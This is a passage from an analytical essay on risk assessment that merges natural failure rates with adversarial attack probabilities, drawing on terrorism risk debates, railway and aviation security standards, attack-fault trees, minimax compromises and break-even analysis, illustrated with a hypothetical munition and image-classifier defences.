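Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in the same journal with *Letter to the Editor*, and the journal also printed a rejoinder by Brown and Cox (2011), *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. As quoted in the rejoinder, Ezell and Collins accused Brown and Cox of having "repackaged" limitations already admitted in the 2010 article. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account, and objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale.

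Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot use knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict conflicts. Brown and Cox were right about counterexamples, but theirs do not show how often the product misleads anyone in practice, and the question about scale was fair.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gave a partial answer. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown taught, had used simple software to carry out more than 100 studies of power grids, pipelines, railways and other networks. The published examples include models in which a defender prepares, an attacker strikes the weakest point, and the defender responds.

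The National Research Council found that treating risk as *some function* of threat, vulnerability and consequence was a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking a problem into parts, but that simply multiplying the three terms was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the terms depend on one another. Analysts could in principle estimate each term conditionally on the others and still multiply them, but they could not so easily represent the feedback when a choice about one term changes the others. The committee had no such objection for floods and hurricanes, where it judged DHS's models to be near the state of the art.

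The review also described what officials did with figures they distrusted. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, a part of DHS that distributes grants, set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant and gave threat a weight of only 20%, or 10% in some programmes, so the result was roughly a measure of population. The Department of Health and Human Services declined to rely on DHS's bioterrorism assessments, partly because it received a finished document and could not vary the inputs. Its staff said that the underlying data and intermediate results would have allowed "much better decisions". An official who receives only R for a munition cannot vary the inputs either.

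### Design B and an enemy who switches

Suppose the authority can choose between Design A and an alternative, Design B. The developers of Design B can claim only that its natural failure rate p is at most 0.003, three times the figure for Design A. But it resists camouflage patches much better, with w at most 0.05 instead of 0.4. At q = 0.01, its merged figure is

0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0035

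Design A's figure is 0.0050, so Design B looks safer. After Design B enters service, however, the enemy finds that patches seldom work and tries a method the developers never tested, perhaps aiming a laser at the camera. This method succeeds 30% of the time. If the enemy attacks as often as before, Design B's figure becomes 0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.0060, which is worse than Design A's.

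The comparison assumes that the laser works no more than 40% of the time on Design A, so the enemy gains nothing by switching to it against that design. The ranking reverses for any new method that defeats Design B more than about 20% of the time. The original claim about patches remains true because it never covered lasers, but the merged figure is now wrong.

A separate allowance for attacks outside the stated limits, written r above, helps only if the analyst increases it for Design B, because blocking patches moves some of the enemy's effort from attacks counted in q to attacks counted in r. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, the decision analyst Gregory Parnell warns that treating an adversary's decisions as "uncertain hazards" can both change the ranking and underestimate the risk.

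### Working out q from the enemy's decision

One way to address these problems is to calculate q instead of supplying it as an input. Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the best outcome. Game theory offers many such models, but they often assume that each side knows how the other values the outcomes, which *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) calls optimistic.

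Adversarial risk analysis relaxes that assumption. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, 2020), and solves the problem for only one side, usually the defender (*Insider threat modeling*, 2019). *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the method to a model that, like the merged figure, contains both an accidental threat and a deliberate one. The accidental threat has an ordinary probability. For the deliberate threat, the defender computes what each attack would be worth to the attacker under each possible set of safeguards, and assumes that the attacker picks the best one. Because the defender is unsure of the attacker's values and beliefs, this gives a probability for each attack under each set of safeguards.

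A simple example using the munition shows how hardening can deter attacks. Suppose the enemy has an opportunity to attack in 1.25% of engagements. It attacks if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost of trying. The analyst does not know that cost but thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and half the value of success.

Against Design A, a patch works 40% of the time, so it is worth trying if the cost is below 40% of the value. The analyst puts the probability of that at 0.4/0.5, or 80%, so q is 80% of 1.25%, or 1%. Against Design B, a patch works only 5% of the time, so the probability that it is worth trying is 10%. If the enemy has the untested method, which works 30% of the time, the probability is 60%.

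| Design and enemy's best attack | w | q | Merged figure R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, patch | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |
| Design B, patch | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.0031 |
| Design B, untested method | 0.3 | 0.0075 | 0.0052 |

In this model, q is proportional to w, so the attack part is proportional to w². Halving w cuts the attack part to a quarter, but an analyst who holds q fixed would expect it to fall only by half. Treating the terms as fixed therefore undervalues hardening that weakens the enemy's best attack. It also overvalues hardening that blocks one attack but leaves another nearly as good, which is why the 0.0035 for Design B was too low.

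Deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the hardening. An enemy that still expects patches to work will keep using them, and q will stay at 0.01. Brown and Cox suggest revealing credible information about defences to make attacks look less attractive. For a weapon, the enemy could also learn from that information which methods the developers tested, and so which to avoid.

The model also requires more judgements than the original formula, because someone has to estimate how often opportunities arise and what an attack costs the enemy. Setting the maximum cost at half the value is as debatable as any direct guess at q. The model's advantage is that its result changes when the design changes.

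### Planning for the worst q

Brown and Cox propose a second method for defenders who cannot say what the attacker might learn. The defender lists the probabilities compatible with the evidence, which they call an uncertainty set, and picks the option whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. In the example of the two plans, splitting the defence leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, while preparing only for Plan B could lead to 342,000. If the attacker turns out to be unable to research anything, this caution adds 60,000 expected deaths.

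Suppose the authority believes that q for the munition lies between 0.001 and 0.1, and allows for an untested attack that defeats Design B 30% of the time. The worst merged figure is 0.041 for Design A and 0.033 for Design B, so the rule selects Design B. If the authority is instead sure that q cannot exceed 0.01, the worst figures are 0.0050 for Design A and 0.0060 for Design B, so the rule selects Design A. The authority no longer needs a best guess at q, but its decision now depends on the highest value of q it is willing to consider.

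### Which products fail

The objections about correlation, switching and deterrence defeat a product whose terms stay fixed while the design changes. They do not defeat one whose terms the analyst estimates afresh for each design. If the enemy has several methods of attack, and uses at most one in any engagement, the formula becomes

R = (1 − Σqᵢ)p + Σqᵢwᵢ

where qᵢ is the chance that the enemy uses method i against this particular design, and wᵢ is the failure rate when it does. This is again the law of total probability, and it remains correct however cleverly the enemy chooses. Ezell and colleagues could accept it, since they asked for new estimates after every change in defences. So could the National Research Council, which allowed for multiplying conditional terms. What the formula cannot supply is the effect of a new safeguard on each qᵢ, which has to come from a model of the enemy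 or from someone's judgement.

The self-defeating estimate is more damaging, because it can make any product the enemy can see wrong. Suppose the enemy expects its opponent to be off guard if the authority's published q is below 0.01, and so attacks in 5% of engagements, but otherwise never attacks. Publishing 0.005 makes the true value 0.05, and publishing 0.05 makes it zero. No published value is correct, and careful conditioning does not help, because the published estimate is itself one of the conditions that determine the true value.

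This result depends on the enemy changing its behaviour abruptly. If its attack rate instead falls steadily, from 2% when the published estimate is zero to nothing when the estimate is 2%, then a published estimate of 1% will be correct. A correct estimate exists whenever the attack rate varies continuously with the published estimate. Keeping the estimate secret also removes the problem.

Secrecy does not help against an enemy that knows more than the defender. If the analyst can list what the enemy might discover and the probability of each discovery, averaging over the list gives a usable q, as it did for the two plans. Otherwise, the analyst has no well-founded value of q to use in the product, although the conditional claim about w still holds.

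## Whether the chance of an attack is a probability at all

The merged figure assumes that q obeys the laws of probability, whether an analyst guesses it or derives it from the enemy's motives. Some safety engineers reject this because they hold that a natural failure rate and a chance of attack belong on different scales, so no formula can add them. Their opponents reply that anyone who is unsure about an event can express that doubt as a probability. Railway and aviation authorities have had to write security rules while the dispute continues.

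### Ladkin's levels

Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, starts with software that has a vulnerability, meaning a mechanism that can put it into a state that causes harm. The software may enter that state by itself in ordinary use. It does so with some frequency, which gives safety engineers their probability of harm. An attacker's chances depend on how far someone has progressed through five levels:

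1. The vulnerability exists, but nobody knows of it.
2. Somebody knows of it, but not what the harmful state is.
3. Somebody knows the harmful state, but not how to bring it about.
4. Somebody has an exploit, a means of forcing the software into that state.
5. Somebody has put the exploit into the system, where it only needs activating.

At the first three levels, the chance of harm is still the ordinary frequency. At level 4 it is far higher, and depends on whether anyone with the skill and access wants to use the exploit. At level 5 it depends only on whether someone is willing and able to activate it. Ladkin asks how an engineer could give the probability that that person has just argued with a lover and wants to do some damage. He concludes that engineers should not speak of probability at levels 4 and 5.

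One of his examples is a device that cuts off a building's electricity when current leaks. Experience suggests that it malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis accepts that rate. An intruder then reprogrammes it through a smart meter. Staff reset it, and the intruder reprogrammes it again the next day. The device now fails daily, which nobody could have predicted from the yearly rate.

Ladkin proposes describing security risk by what is possible and reserving frequency for safety. For vulnerabilities that affect safety, he redefines the levels as unknown, known without an exploit, exploit available, a way to insert it available, and exploit installed. He then states the risk as the level reached, the severity of the worst hazard, and a note of how the attack works. An attack from outside, through inputs the system normally accepts, needs no installation, so its highest level is 3.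 A camouflage patch against Design A would be such an attack, and the munition would be at level 3 once the enemy had a pattern that works.

The scale cannot show whether the enemy uses that pattern every day or once in ten years. Ladkin's reason for excluding frequency is also questionable. He argues that the chance of an attack depends on social factors, which can change while the engineering stays the same. But the operational profile depends on social factors too, since commanders decide whether the munition flies at dusk or near a hospital. If social causes ruled out probability, they would rule out much of p as well. Better reasons for treating q differently are that records of attacks are scarce and that an enemy picks the conditions to cause a failure.

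### Multiplying ranks

Many organisations avoid stating q by rating likelihood in words, giving each word a number, and multiplying that number by a score for impact. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, examined one such scheme in a 2015 draft of part 3-2 of IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The draft's sample table ranked likelihood from 1 ("remote") to 5 ("certain") and impact from 1 ("trivial") to 5 ("critical"). Risk was the product of the two. To find the security level a system needed, the user divided the risk by 4, subtracted a quarter, rounded down, and capped the result at 4. A "likely" event with "major" impact scored 4 × 4 = 16 and required level 3.

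Braband, a railway engineer at Siemens, objected that ranks give only an order. An impact of 3 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody knows by how much. Multiplication is undefined for such data, just as it would be if the table had used letters and the user had to multiply B by C.

For example, an "unlikely" event with "critical" impact scores 2 × 5 = 10, more than a "possible" event with "moderate" impact, which scores 3 × 3 = 9. Renumbering the five likelihoods as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 preserves their order but raises the "possible" event's score to 12, which makes it the greater risk although neither event has changed. Attaching real quantities to the ranks does not solve the problem. Braband showed that in a similar scoring system for equipment failures, two scenarios with the same score could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

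The draft failed its vote and the committee had to start again. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), Braband attributed this mainly to theoretical flaws and a poor fit with the rest of the series. Elsewhere in IEC 62443, security levels are defined by the type of attacker, from level 1, which protects against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, which protects against skilled and highly motivated attackers with extended resources. A system also needs seven levels, one for each area of protection, such as access control or data confidentiality. The draft's formula gave one number, with no method for turning it into seven and no explanation of how it related to attackers. Nobody had justified setting the tolerable risk at 4 either. A "major" impact with "remote" likelihood scored exactly 4, so under the formula the system needed no protection,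 which Braband thought made no sense where safety was at stake.

The merged figure is well defined as long as its inputs are real quantities, such as a 0.01 chance of attack multiplied by a failure rate of 0.4. But if intelligence staff say only that an attack is "unlikely" and an analyst writes down 0.01, the product depends on a number nobody estimated.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Bayesians define probability as a degree of belief, which can apply to an event that will happen once or never. Someone whose degree of belief in an attack is 0.01 thinks £1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the attack happens. Beyerer and Geisler (2016), in *A Framework for a Uniform Quantitative Description of Risk*, give the example of life on Mars. Life either exists there or does not, and no series of trials could yield a frequency, but someone who has studied the planet can still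 hold a degree of belief of 0.0001 that it exists. On this view, the lovers' quarrel can also have a probability. Ezell and colleagues used the same idea to defend attack probabilities as judgements based on present knowledge.

Beyerer and Geisler put accidents and attacks into one sum:

Risk = Σ (chance of accident × expected cost) + Σ (chance of attack × expected cost) + cost of protection

Each attacker is assumed to strike wherever the expected gain, minus effort and likely punishment, is greatest. The chance of an attack is the product of three degrees of belief, that the attacker has the motive, the means and the opportunity. Like threat and vulnerability, these may depend on one another. If each is 0.5 and the three are independent, the chance is 0.125, but it could be as high as 0.5 if enemies who want to attack also acquire the means and seek out the opportunity.

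The beliefs themselves have to come from somewhere. Beyerer and Geisler suggest the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the known facts. Entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σ Pr(x) log Pr(x)

With no facts, the principle of indifference gives "attack" and "no attack" 0.5 each. Design A's merged figure would then be about 0.2, forty times the 0.005 that followed from q = 0.01. The answer also depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If the list is "no attack", "patch" and "laser", each gets one third, and the chance of attack rises to two thirds without any new information. Facts about the enemy would reduce this effect, but an analyst with plenty of facts has less need of the principle.

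Beyerer and Geisler admit that estimating the probabilities is "far from trivial". For very rare events, they suggest instead leaving out the chance of the event and stating the risk on condition that it occurs. Applied to an attack, this gives a conditional claim like the one about w.

### Three objections to q

Critics of attack probabilities may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different answer.

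The most radical claim is that q has no meaning. This follows if probability can only be a frequency in repeated trials, because nobody can rerun next year's war. The betting definition gives q a meaning without repetition, so the claim fails for anyone who accepts that definition. Ladkin's argument does not depend on the claim, since he objects to using probabilities of attack in engineering but not in intelligence analysis.

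A weaker claim is that q has a meaning but no precise value. Staff may be sure that an attack on the next engagement is less likely than not, but have no reason to set q at 0.01 rather than 0.02.

Finally, someone may accept that an analyst holds an exact q and still say that no authority should rely on it. Braband gives two reasons. Lives are at stake in a safety assessment, and an authority has to accept the result, which is difficult when a figure is subjective. The threat can also change at once when someone discovers a new vulnerability. A Bayesian can agree with all of this, because it concerns approval and not the nature of probability. The objection is stronger if the developer who supplies q also gains from a low value. It would be weaker if analysts could show that their past estimates were accurate.

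### Imprecise probability

The theory of imprecise probability accepts that q may have no precise value, but keeps the mathematics of probability. The assessor gives a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the most the assessor would pay for a ticket worth £1 if an attack happens, and the upper is the least the assessor would sell it for. Complete ignorance is the range from 0 to 1 instead of the single value 0.5, and that range stays the same if someone divides "attack" into "patch" and "laser". Ladkin's view fits this theory quite well. While nobody knows of a vulnerability, the chance that someone deliberately exploits it is zero, and once an exploit exists, engineering knowledge alone leaves that chance anywhere between 0 and 1.

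A range for q is sometimes enough to choose between two designs. Design B may err more often than Design A in ordinary use, but it resists patches better. Suppose patches are the only threat, and intelligence staff will say only that q lies between 0.01 and 0.05, whichever design the force buys. The merged figure is then between 0.0050 and 0.0210 for Design A, and between 0.0035 and 0.0054 for Design B. These ranges overlap slightly, but both designs face the same enemy, so they should be compared at the same value of q. Design B has the lower figure at every q in the range, so the authority can choose it without settling on a value.

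If the staff will commit only to a range for q from 0.001 to 0.05, the range doesn't settle which design is better, because Design A is better at the bottom and Design B at the top. A Bayesian would say that the assessor should weight the possible values of q and use their average, since the merged figure is linear in q. With equal weights on 0.001 and 0.05, the average is 0.0255 and Design B is better. But an assessor who cannot choose between the two values may have no better grounds for weighting them equally.

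### One number from failures and attacks

Other engineers have computed a single figure, often with an attack-fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and its possible causes below, including both breakdowns and an attacker's steps. Causes are joined by an AND gate if all of them must occur to produce the event above, or by an OR gate if any one is enough. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst instead multiplies the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1.

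Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, illustrate their method with a drone that crashes into a person. They use illustrative probabilities of 0.7 for a damaged rotor and 0.2 for a miscalculation. An attacker can also flood the drone with messages, which takes two steps with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, giving 0.08 for both. The chance of a crash is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 without the attack and 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.78, with it. But 0.1 and 0.8 are the chances that each step succeeds when someone attempts it. Using them in the tree therefore means assuming that somebody will certainly try, which amounts to setting q to 1.

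Their full software takes its attack figures from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates how likely attackers are to use each known software flaw. It converts a score s into a daily rate:

λ = −ln(1 − s) / 30

Pekaric and colleagues combine a score for the chance of an attack with the natural failure rates to get one mean time to failure. Their formula assumes that the score covers 30 days, so a score of 0.1 implies an average wait of 285 days before an attack. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the score as covering the first 12 months after a flaw becomes public, which would make the average wait about nine and a half years. The score also concerns attacks anywhere in the world, not attacks on one particular drone.

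Pekaric and colleagues say that engineers still debate whether probabilities of attack and failure can be merged, and advise using their result only to compare configurations of the same system. Even then, if every attack rate is twelve times too high and the failure rates are correct, a configuration open to attack can wrongly rank as riskier than one that breaks down more often. In a workshop with seven researchers, one asked whether anyone would want to rely on the calculated figures, since many successful attacks go unrecorded.

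*A Framework for Quantifying Safety-Critical Threat Scenarios Using Bayesian Networks* (Jahn, 2025) also puts failures and attacks into one probability model, but adds the shortest time an attack would need. In an invented example, a configuration error raises the probability of a dangerous scenario from 0.0003 to 0.0030, still well below the threshold of 0.01. The rating changes from safe to medium risk only because the time needed falls from 25 units to 9, below the threshold of 15. Jahn, who works at Airbus Defence and Space, notes that realistic times are hard to obtain, especially for new designs. The paper models one real system, an aircraft's radio altimeter, but includes only failures in that model, so it does not test the attack figures on a real system.

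### An infusion pump with two ratings

Steiner and Liggesmeyer, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, use the same kind of tree but do not give attacks a probability. They point out that data are scarce because companies conceal successful attacks. The steps of an attack are also not independent, since an attacker who completes one will most probably try the next. They give breakdowns a probability and attacks a rank of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), based on factors such as cost, access and motivation.

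Their example is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. The harm at the top of the tree is a wrong dose with no alarm. Seven minimal cut sets lead to it, each a combination of causes that is just sufficient to produce the harm:

| Combination of causes | Probability | Attack rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pump unit sets wrong values | 10⁻⁷ | none |
| Attacker connects to the pump's network port and logs in | none | 3 (high) |
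| User enters wrong values and the check on them fails | 10⁻¹³ | none |
| Pump driver fails together with the alarm, error handler, flow monitor or sensors (four combinations) | 10⁻¹⁵ each | none |

The attack is modelled on a published flaw in a real pump. Anyone who could plug in a cable could take full control without a password, so both steps get a 3.

Every cause in a combination has to occur, so the probabilities multiply and the attack takes the lowest rank among its steps. Only one combination has to occur, so the probabilities of the combinations are joined as at an OR gate, giving 1.000001 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack takes the highest rank among them, which is 3. Choosing the lowest or highest rank requires only an order, so Braband's objection does not apply. The final rating is the pair (about 10⁻⁷, high).

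To turn the pair into one number, someone would have to decide what probability "high" stands for. If it is one in 100, the total is 0.0100001, and the six kinds of breakdown make almost no difference to it. The pair shows that the pump is very reliable but easy to attack. However, the pair alone doesn't tell a hospital whether to choose this pump or one rated (10⁻⁶, low), because neither is better on both counts. Steiner and Liggesmeyer accept that the analyst must then decide which rating takes priority.

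They also recommend making the attack rank matter less by changing the design so that no attack can succeed without a breakdown. Suppose the makers add a separate dose limiter that fails with probability 10⁻⁷. A wrong dose through the network port would then require both an attack and a failed limiter. Even if attacks were certain, they would add at most 10⁻⁷, and the total would be no more than about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The makers could state that figure without knowing q, provided the attacker cannot disable the limiter. The equivalent for Design A would be a second check on the target that no patch could influence.

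In *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield*, Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues (2026) apply similar rules to a system that stops electric-car chargers from overloading the power grid. They rank attacks by the effort required, and they also rank breakdowns because exact probabilities are hard to obtain. They warn that converting the ranks to numbers without data "may be pure guesswork". But ranks lose information, because a combination of ten "medium" breakdowns gets the same rating as a single one, although all ten are far less likely to occur together.

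### Railway and aviation rules

A German railway guideline from 2015, DKE 0831-104, avoids estimating the likelihood of an attack. As Braband describes it, assessors first ask whether anyone might attack the equipment deliberately. If not, it needs only level 1. Otherwise, they take a realistic attacker and look up a provisional level:

| Attacker's know-how | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
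|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Specific to the system | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended | 3 | 4 | 4 |

They lower the result by one level, and never by more, if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited harm. Moving down one level is legitimate even when the distances between levels are unknown, because the levels are ordered.

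Braband finds no simple match between security levels and safety integrity levels, the grades that railway engineers use for how dependable a safety function must be. The two scales overlap at the bottom, where security level 1 concerns accidents and foreseeable misuse. Existing railway safety standards directly cover more than half of level 1's 41 requirements, and Braband proposes moving all 41 into the ordinary safety specification.

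The guideline still depends on a judgement about likelihood. The railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers are realistic, and the equipment need not withstand the others. In effect, they assign zero probability to any attacker they consider far-fetched. Braband acknowledges the criticism that the method focuses too much on the attacker's capability, and suggests checking the result against a table of likelihood and impact, without multiplying the ranks.

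European aviation rules also replace the chance of attack with its difficulty. In the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), risk combines the severity of the consequences with "the potentiality to attack (or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking)". No single limit applies to all aircraft, so a threat with a "major" safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. Manufacturers may use another method if EASA agrees. They must also assess new threats after the aircraft enters service, which partly addresses the worry that a security judgement can suddenly become outdated.

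The detailed methods are in industry documents. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203A*, by the security testing firm Pen Test Partners, describes one of these documents, under which assessors score an attack by the preparation it needs, the time available for it, and the skill and tools it requires, and rate protection from 0 to 30. If they reach that rating by adding points for unlike things, Braband's objection to arithmetic on ranks applies here too.

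EASA's 2020 text refers to ED-202A, the 2014 edition of the industry's security process. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced that edition. The methods document, ED-203A (2018), is still in use, and EUROCAE's *ER-042 Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026) answers manufacturers' questions about using it with ED-202B.

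## Accepting each claim against its own threshold

An authority that has no value of q it trusts can leave q out of the decision and judge the two claims separately. It sets one limit, p*, for the natural failure rate and another, w*, for the failure rate under attack. It accepts a design only if

p ≤ p* and w ≤ w*

Each design can be plotted as a point, with p on the horizontal axis and w on the vertical axis. The two-threshold rule accepts the designs inside a rectangle at the bottom left, p* wide and w* high. A limit on the merged figure accepts those inside a triangle, under the line where (1 − q)p + qw equals the highest permitted R. At q = 0.01 that line is steep, because lowering w by 0.099 offsets only an extra 0.001 in p. If the limit on R is 0.005, a design that hardly ever fails by itself can pass with w close to 0.5. The two-threshold rule rejects any design with w above w*, however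 low its p. But a design in the rectangle's top right corner, which barely meets both thresholds, may have a higher R than one the rule rejects.

The rectangle also limits R at every value of q, since R is an average of p and w. With p* = 0.002 and w* = 0.1, an accepted design fails in at most one engagement in ten even if the enemy mounts the stated attack every time.

### Three designs

Designs A and B both fail under those limits. Design A's p of 0.001 is well inside the limit, but its w of 0.4 is four times the limit for w. Design B fails because its p of 0.003 is too high, although its w of 0.05 is acceptable. If a third developer offered Design C, with p at most 0.0019 and w at most 0.09, it would narrowly pass both tests.

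| Attack probability q | R for Design A | R for Design B | R for Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0028 |
| 0.1 | 0.0409 | 0.0077 | 0.0107 |

The authority accepted C and refused A and B. If q is 0.001, A has a lower merged figure than C. C is better than A at q = 0.01, but B is the best design at q = 0.1.

With separate limits, each developer can see what is missing. If B's figure of 0.003 comes from 1,000 random tests without a failure, another 500 without a failure would lower it to 0.002, and B would pass. A's developers need a better defence or a tighter proof, and more random testing cannot help them.

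### Limiting one figure and minimising the other

Statisticians have developed a compromise between averages and worst cases. They define the risk of a decision procedure as its average loss when the world is in a given state. One school chose the procedure with the lowest average risk over some assumed distribution of states. Another chose the minimax procedure, whose highest risk in any state is as low as possible. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed considering only procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount, then picking the one with the lowest average risk under a distribution guessed from experience.

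For the munition, the operational profile is the guessed distribution, so p is the average risk and w is the maximum. The lowest w is B's 0.05, so if the authority allows an excess of 0.05, w is capped at 0.1. Designs B and C both qualify, and C is chosen because its p is lower. If the allowed excess were 0.01, only B would qualify. If it were 0.35, A would also qualify and would be chosen.

Hodges and Lehmann set the cap relative to the best worst case among the available options, so at least one option always qualifies. Their rule is therefore suited to choosing among designs, but it can't be used to decide whether to field any of them. With a fixed w*, every design could be rejected.

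The compromise turns out to be closely related to the merged figure. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) restates a result of Hodges and Lehmann that the capped problem is equivalent to minimising the highest average risk over all distributions of the form

(1 − ε)G₀ + εH

Here G₀ is the guessed distribution, H can be any distribution, and ε depends on the cap. This is Huber's contamination model again, and the average risk under the worst H is R with q replaced by ε. An authority that caps w at 0.1 and then minimises p chooses Design C. Minimising R with any q between about 0.29% and 2.7% leads to the same choice.

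The equivalence holds only with a continuous range of options, which weapon buyers don't have, though statisticians usually do. Suppose the only choices are Designs A, B and D, where D has p = 0.002 and w = 0.24. A buyer who caps w at 0.25 would choose D, even though at every value of q either A or B has a lower merged figure.

Machine-learning researchers use the same idea in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) minimises a model's loss under attack while holding its ordinary loss to a stated level, and notes that the theory also works with the two losses swapped. Someone still has to choose the level. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) set its limits by trial and error, adjusting them until the models reached particular accuracies under attack. That is a sensible way to explore what is possible, but an authority that set w* this way would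 be basing it on what developers can achieve rather than on how much harm it is willing to accept.

### Break-even attack probabilities

The break-even attack probability is the value of q at which two designs have the same merged figure. For A and B, the extra natural failures of B must balance the extra failures of A under attack:

(1 − q)(0.003 − 0.001) = q(0.4 − 0.05)

q = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.35) ≈ 0.0057

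So B is better than A if the enemy attacks more than about 0.57% of engagements, or one in 176. For A and C, the break-even value is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.31), or about 0.29%, which is one in 345. For B and C, it is about 2.7%, or one in 37. So A is best below 0.29%, C between 0.29% and 2.7%, and B above that.

An analyst who has the break-even values only has to say which side of them q probably lies on, instead of picking a number for q and defending it. Two analysts who put q at 0.5% and 2% disagree by a factor of four, but both would choose C. If intelligence staff will say only that q is between 0.1% and 1%, the choice between A and C stays open, but they know to look for evidence on whether attacks will be rarer than one in 345.

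American security officials have used this method, called break-even analysis, for years, and DHS (2010) included it in its lexicon of risk terms. According to IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*, analysts calculate the lowest threat probability at which a security measure is worth its cost, and decision-makers compare that figure with how likely they believe the threat is. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied the approach to a proposed rule on documents for people entering the United States by land, because the data were too poor for a full estimate of the rule's benefits.

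The best worked example is *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?* (von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan, 2006), which asks whether US airlines should install devices that deflect shoulder-fired missiles. In its base case, the devices cost $10 billion over ten years and false alarms cost another $1 billion. Without the devices, an attempted attack has an expected cost of $37 billion, mostly from damage to the economy. The devices deter half of attempts and deflect 80% of the missiles that would otherwise hit, which cuts the expected cost to about $8 billion for each attack that terrorists would have attempted without them. The saving is roughly $30 billion times the chance of an attempt, so the devices pay for themselves if that chance exceeds 11/30, or about 37% over ten years. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan rounded this to 40% when they spoke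 to officials, to avoid false precision.

They had first presented a base case with a 50% chance of attack, in which the total expected cost was about $15 billion with the devices and $19 billion without them. Opponents of the devices objected strongly, and supporters objected when shown results pointing the other way. They then dropped the base case and showed how the answer changed as they varied each input, with the chance of attack running from 0 to 1. The other inputs still required judgement. Their second scenario halves the economic loss to $50 billion, which on their figures would raise the break-even chance of attack to about 73%.

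For image classifiers, *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) derives the same formula as for the munition. A defence is not worth having if the attacker can alter at most a share

Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

of the inputs, where Δacc is the ordinary accuracy the defence costs and Δrob the accuracy it gains under attack. For the defences in the paper, the break-even shares were about 17% and 10%. In an earlier example, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) put the figure at 7.1%. More recent models are no cheaper to defend. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a defended model with 78.80% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 62.12% under attack, against 93.58% on ordinary photographs for an undefended reference model. If attacks always defeat the undefended model, the break-even share is about 19%.

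The munition's share, 0.57%, is far below these because the invented Design B gives up only 0.2 percentage points of ordinary accuracy to gain 35 under attack. Real defences have given up much more ordinary accuracy. With such a defence, an authority would need to expect frequent attacks to justify choosing the hardened design, unless a failure under attack did more harm than an ordinary one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the related point that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable.

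A break-even value is only as reliable as the claims behind it, and it assumes that the enemy attacks both designs equally often. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* warns that attackers may prefer the more vulnerable model and that a smarter attack would shift the result. If the enemy switches to the method in the earlier example, which defeats B 30% of the time, the break-even value for A and B rises from 0.57% to about 2.0%. The value also depends on the upper bounds on p. If B's developers extended their 1,000 failure-free tests to 3,000, B's bound on p would match A's, and B would be better at any q above zero.

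### Objections to separate thresholds

Critics object that thresholds contain an unstated trade-off. With p* = 0.002, reducing p from 0.0021 to 0.0019 can decide whether the authority accepts a design, while reducing it further to 0.001 has no effect on the decision. Vatn made this complaint in *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* about Norwegian offshore oil, where regulations required companies to set their own limits on the probability of serious events. Vatn thought that companies often set these limits rather arbitrarily, and that it would often be better to replace some of them with explicit trade-offs. Vatn also thought that setting more limits makes a company more likely to miss the best overall solution.

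Even so, Vatn wanted to keep some limits and to weigh the costs and benefits of the options that satisfy them. One of Vatn's examples has the same form as w*. It limits the probability that all escape routes from central positions on a platform are blocked within an hour *if* an accident occurs.

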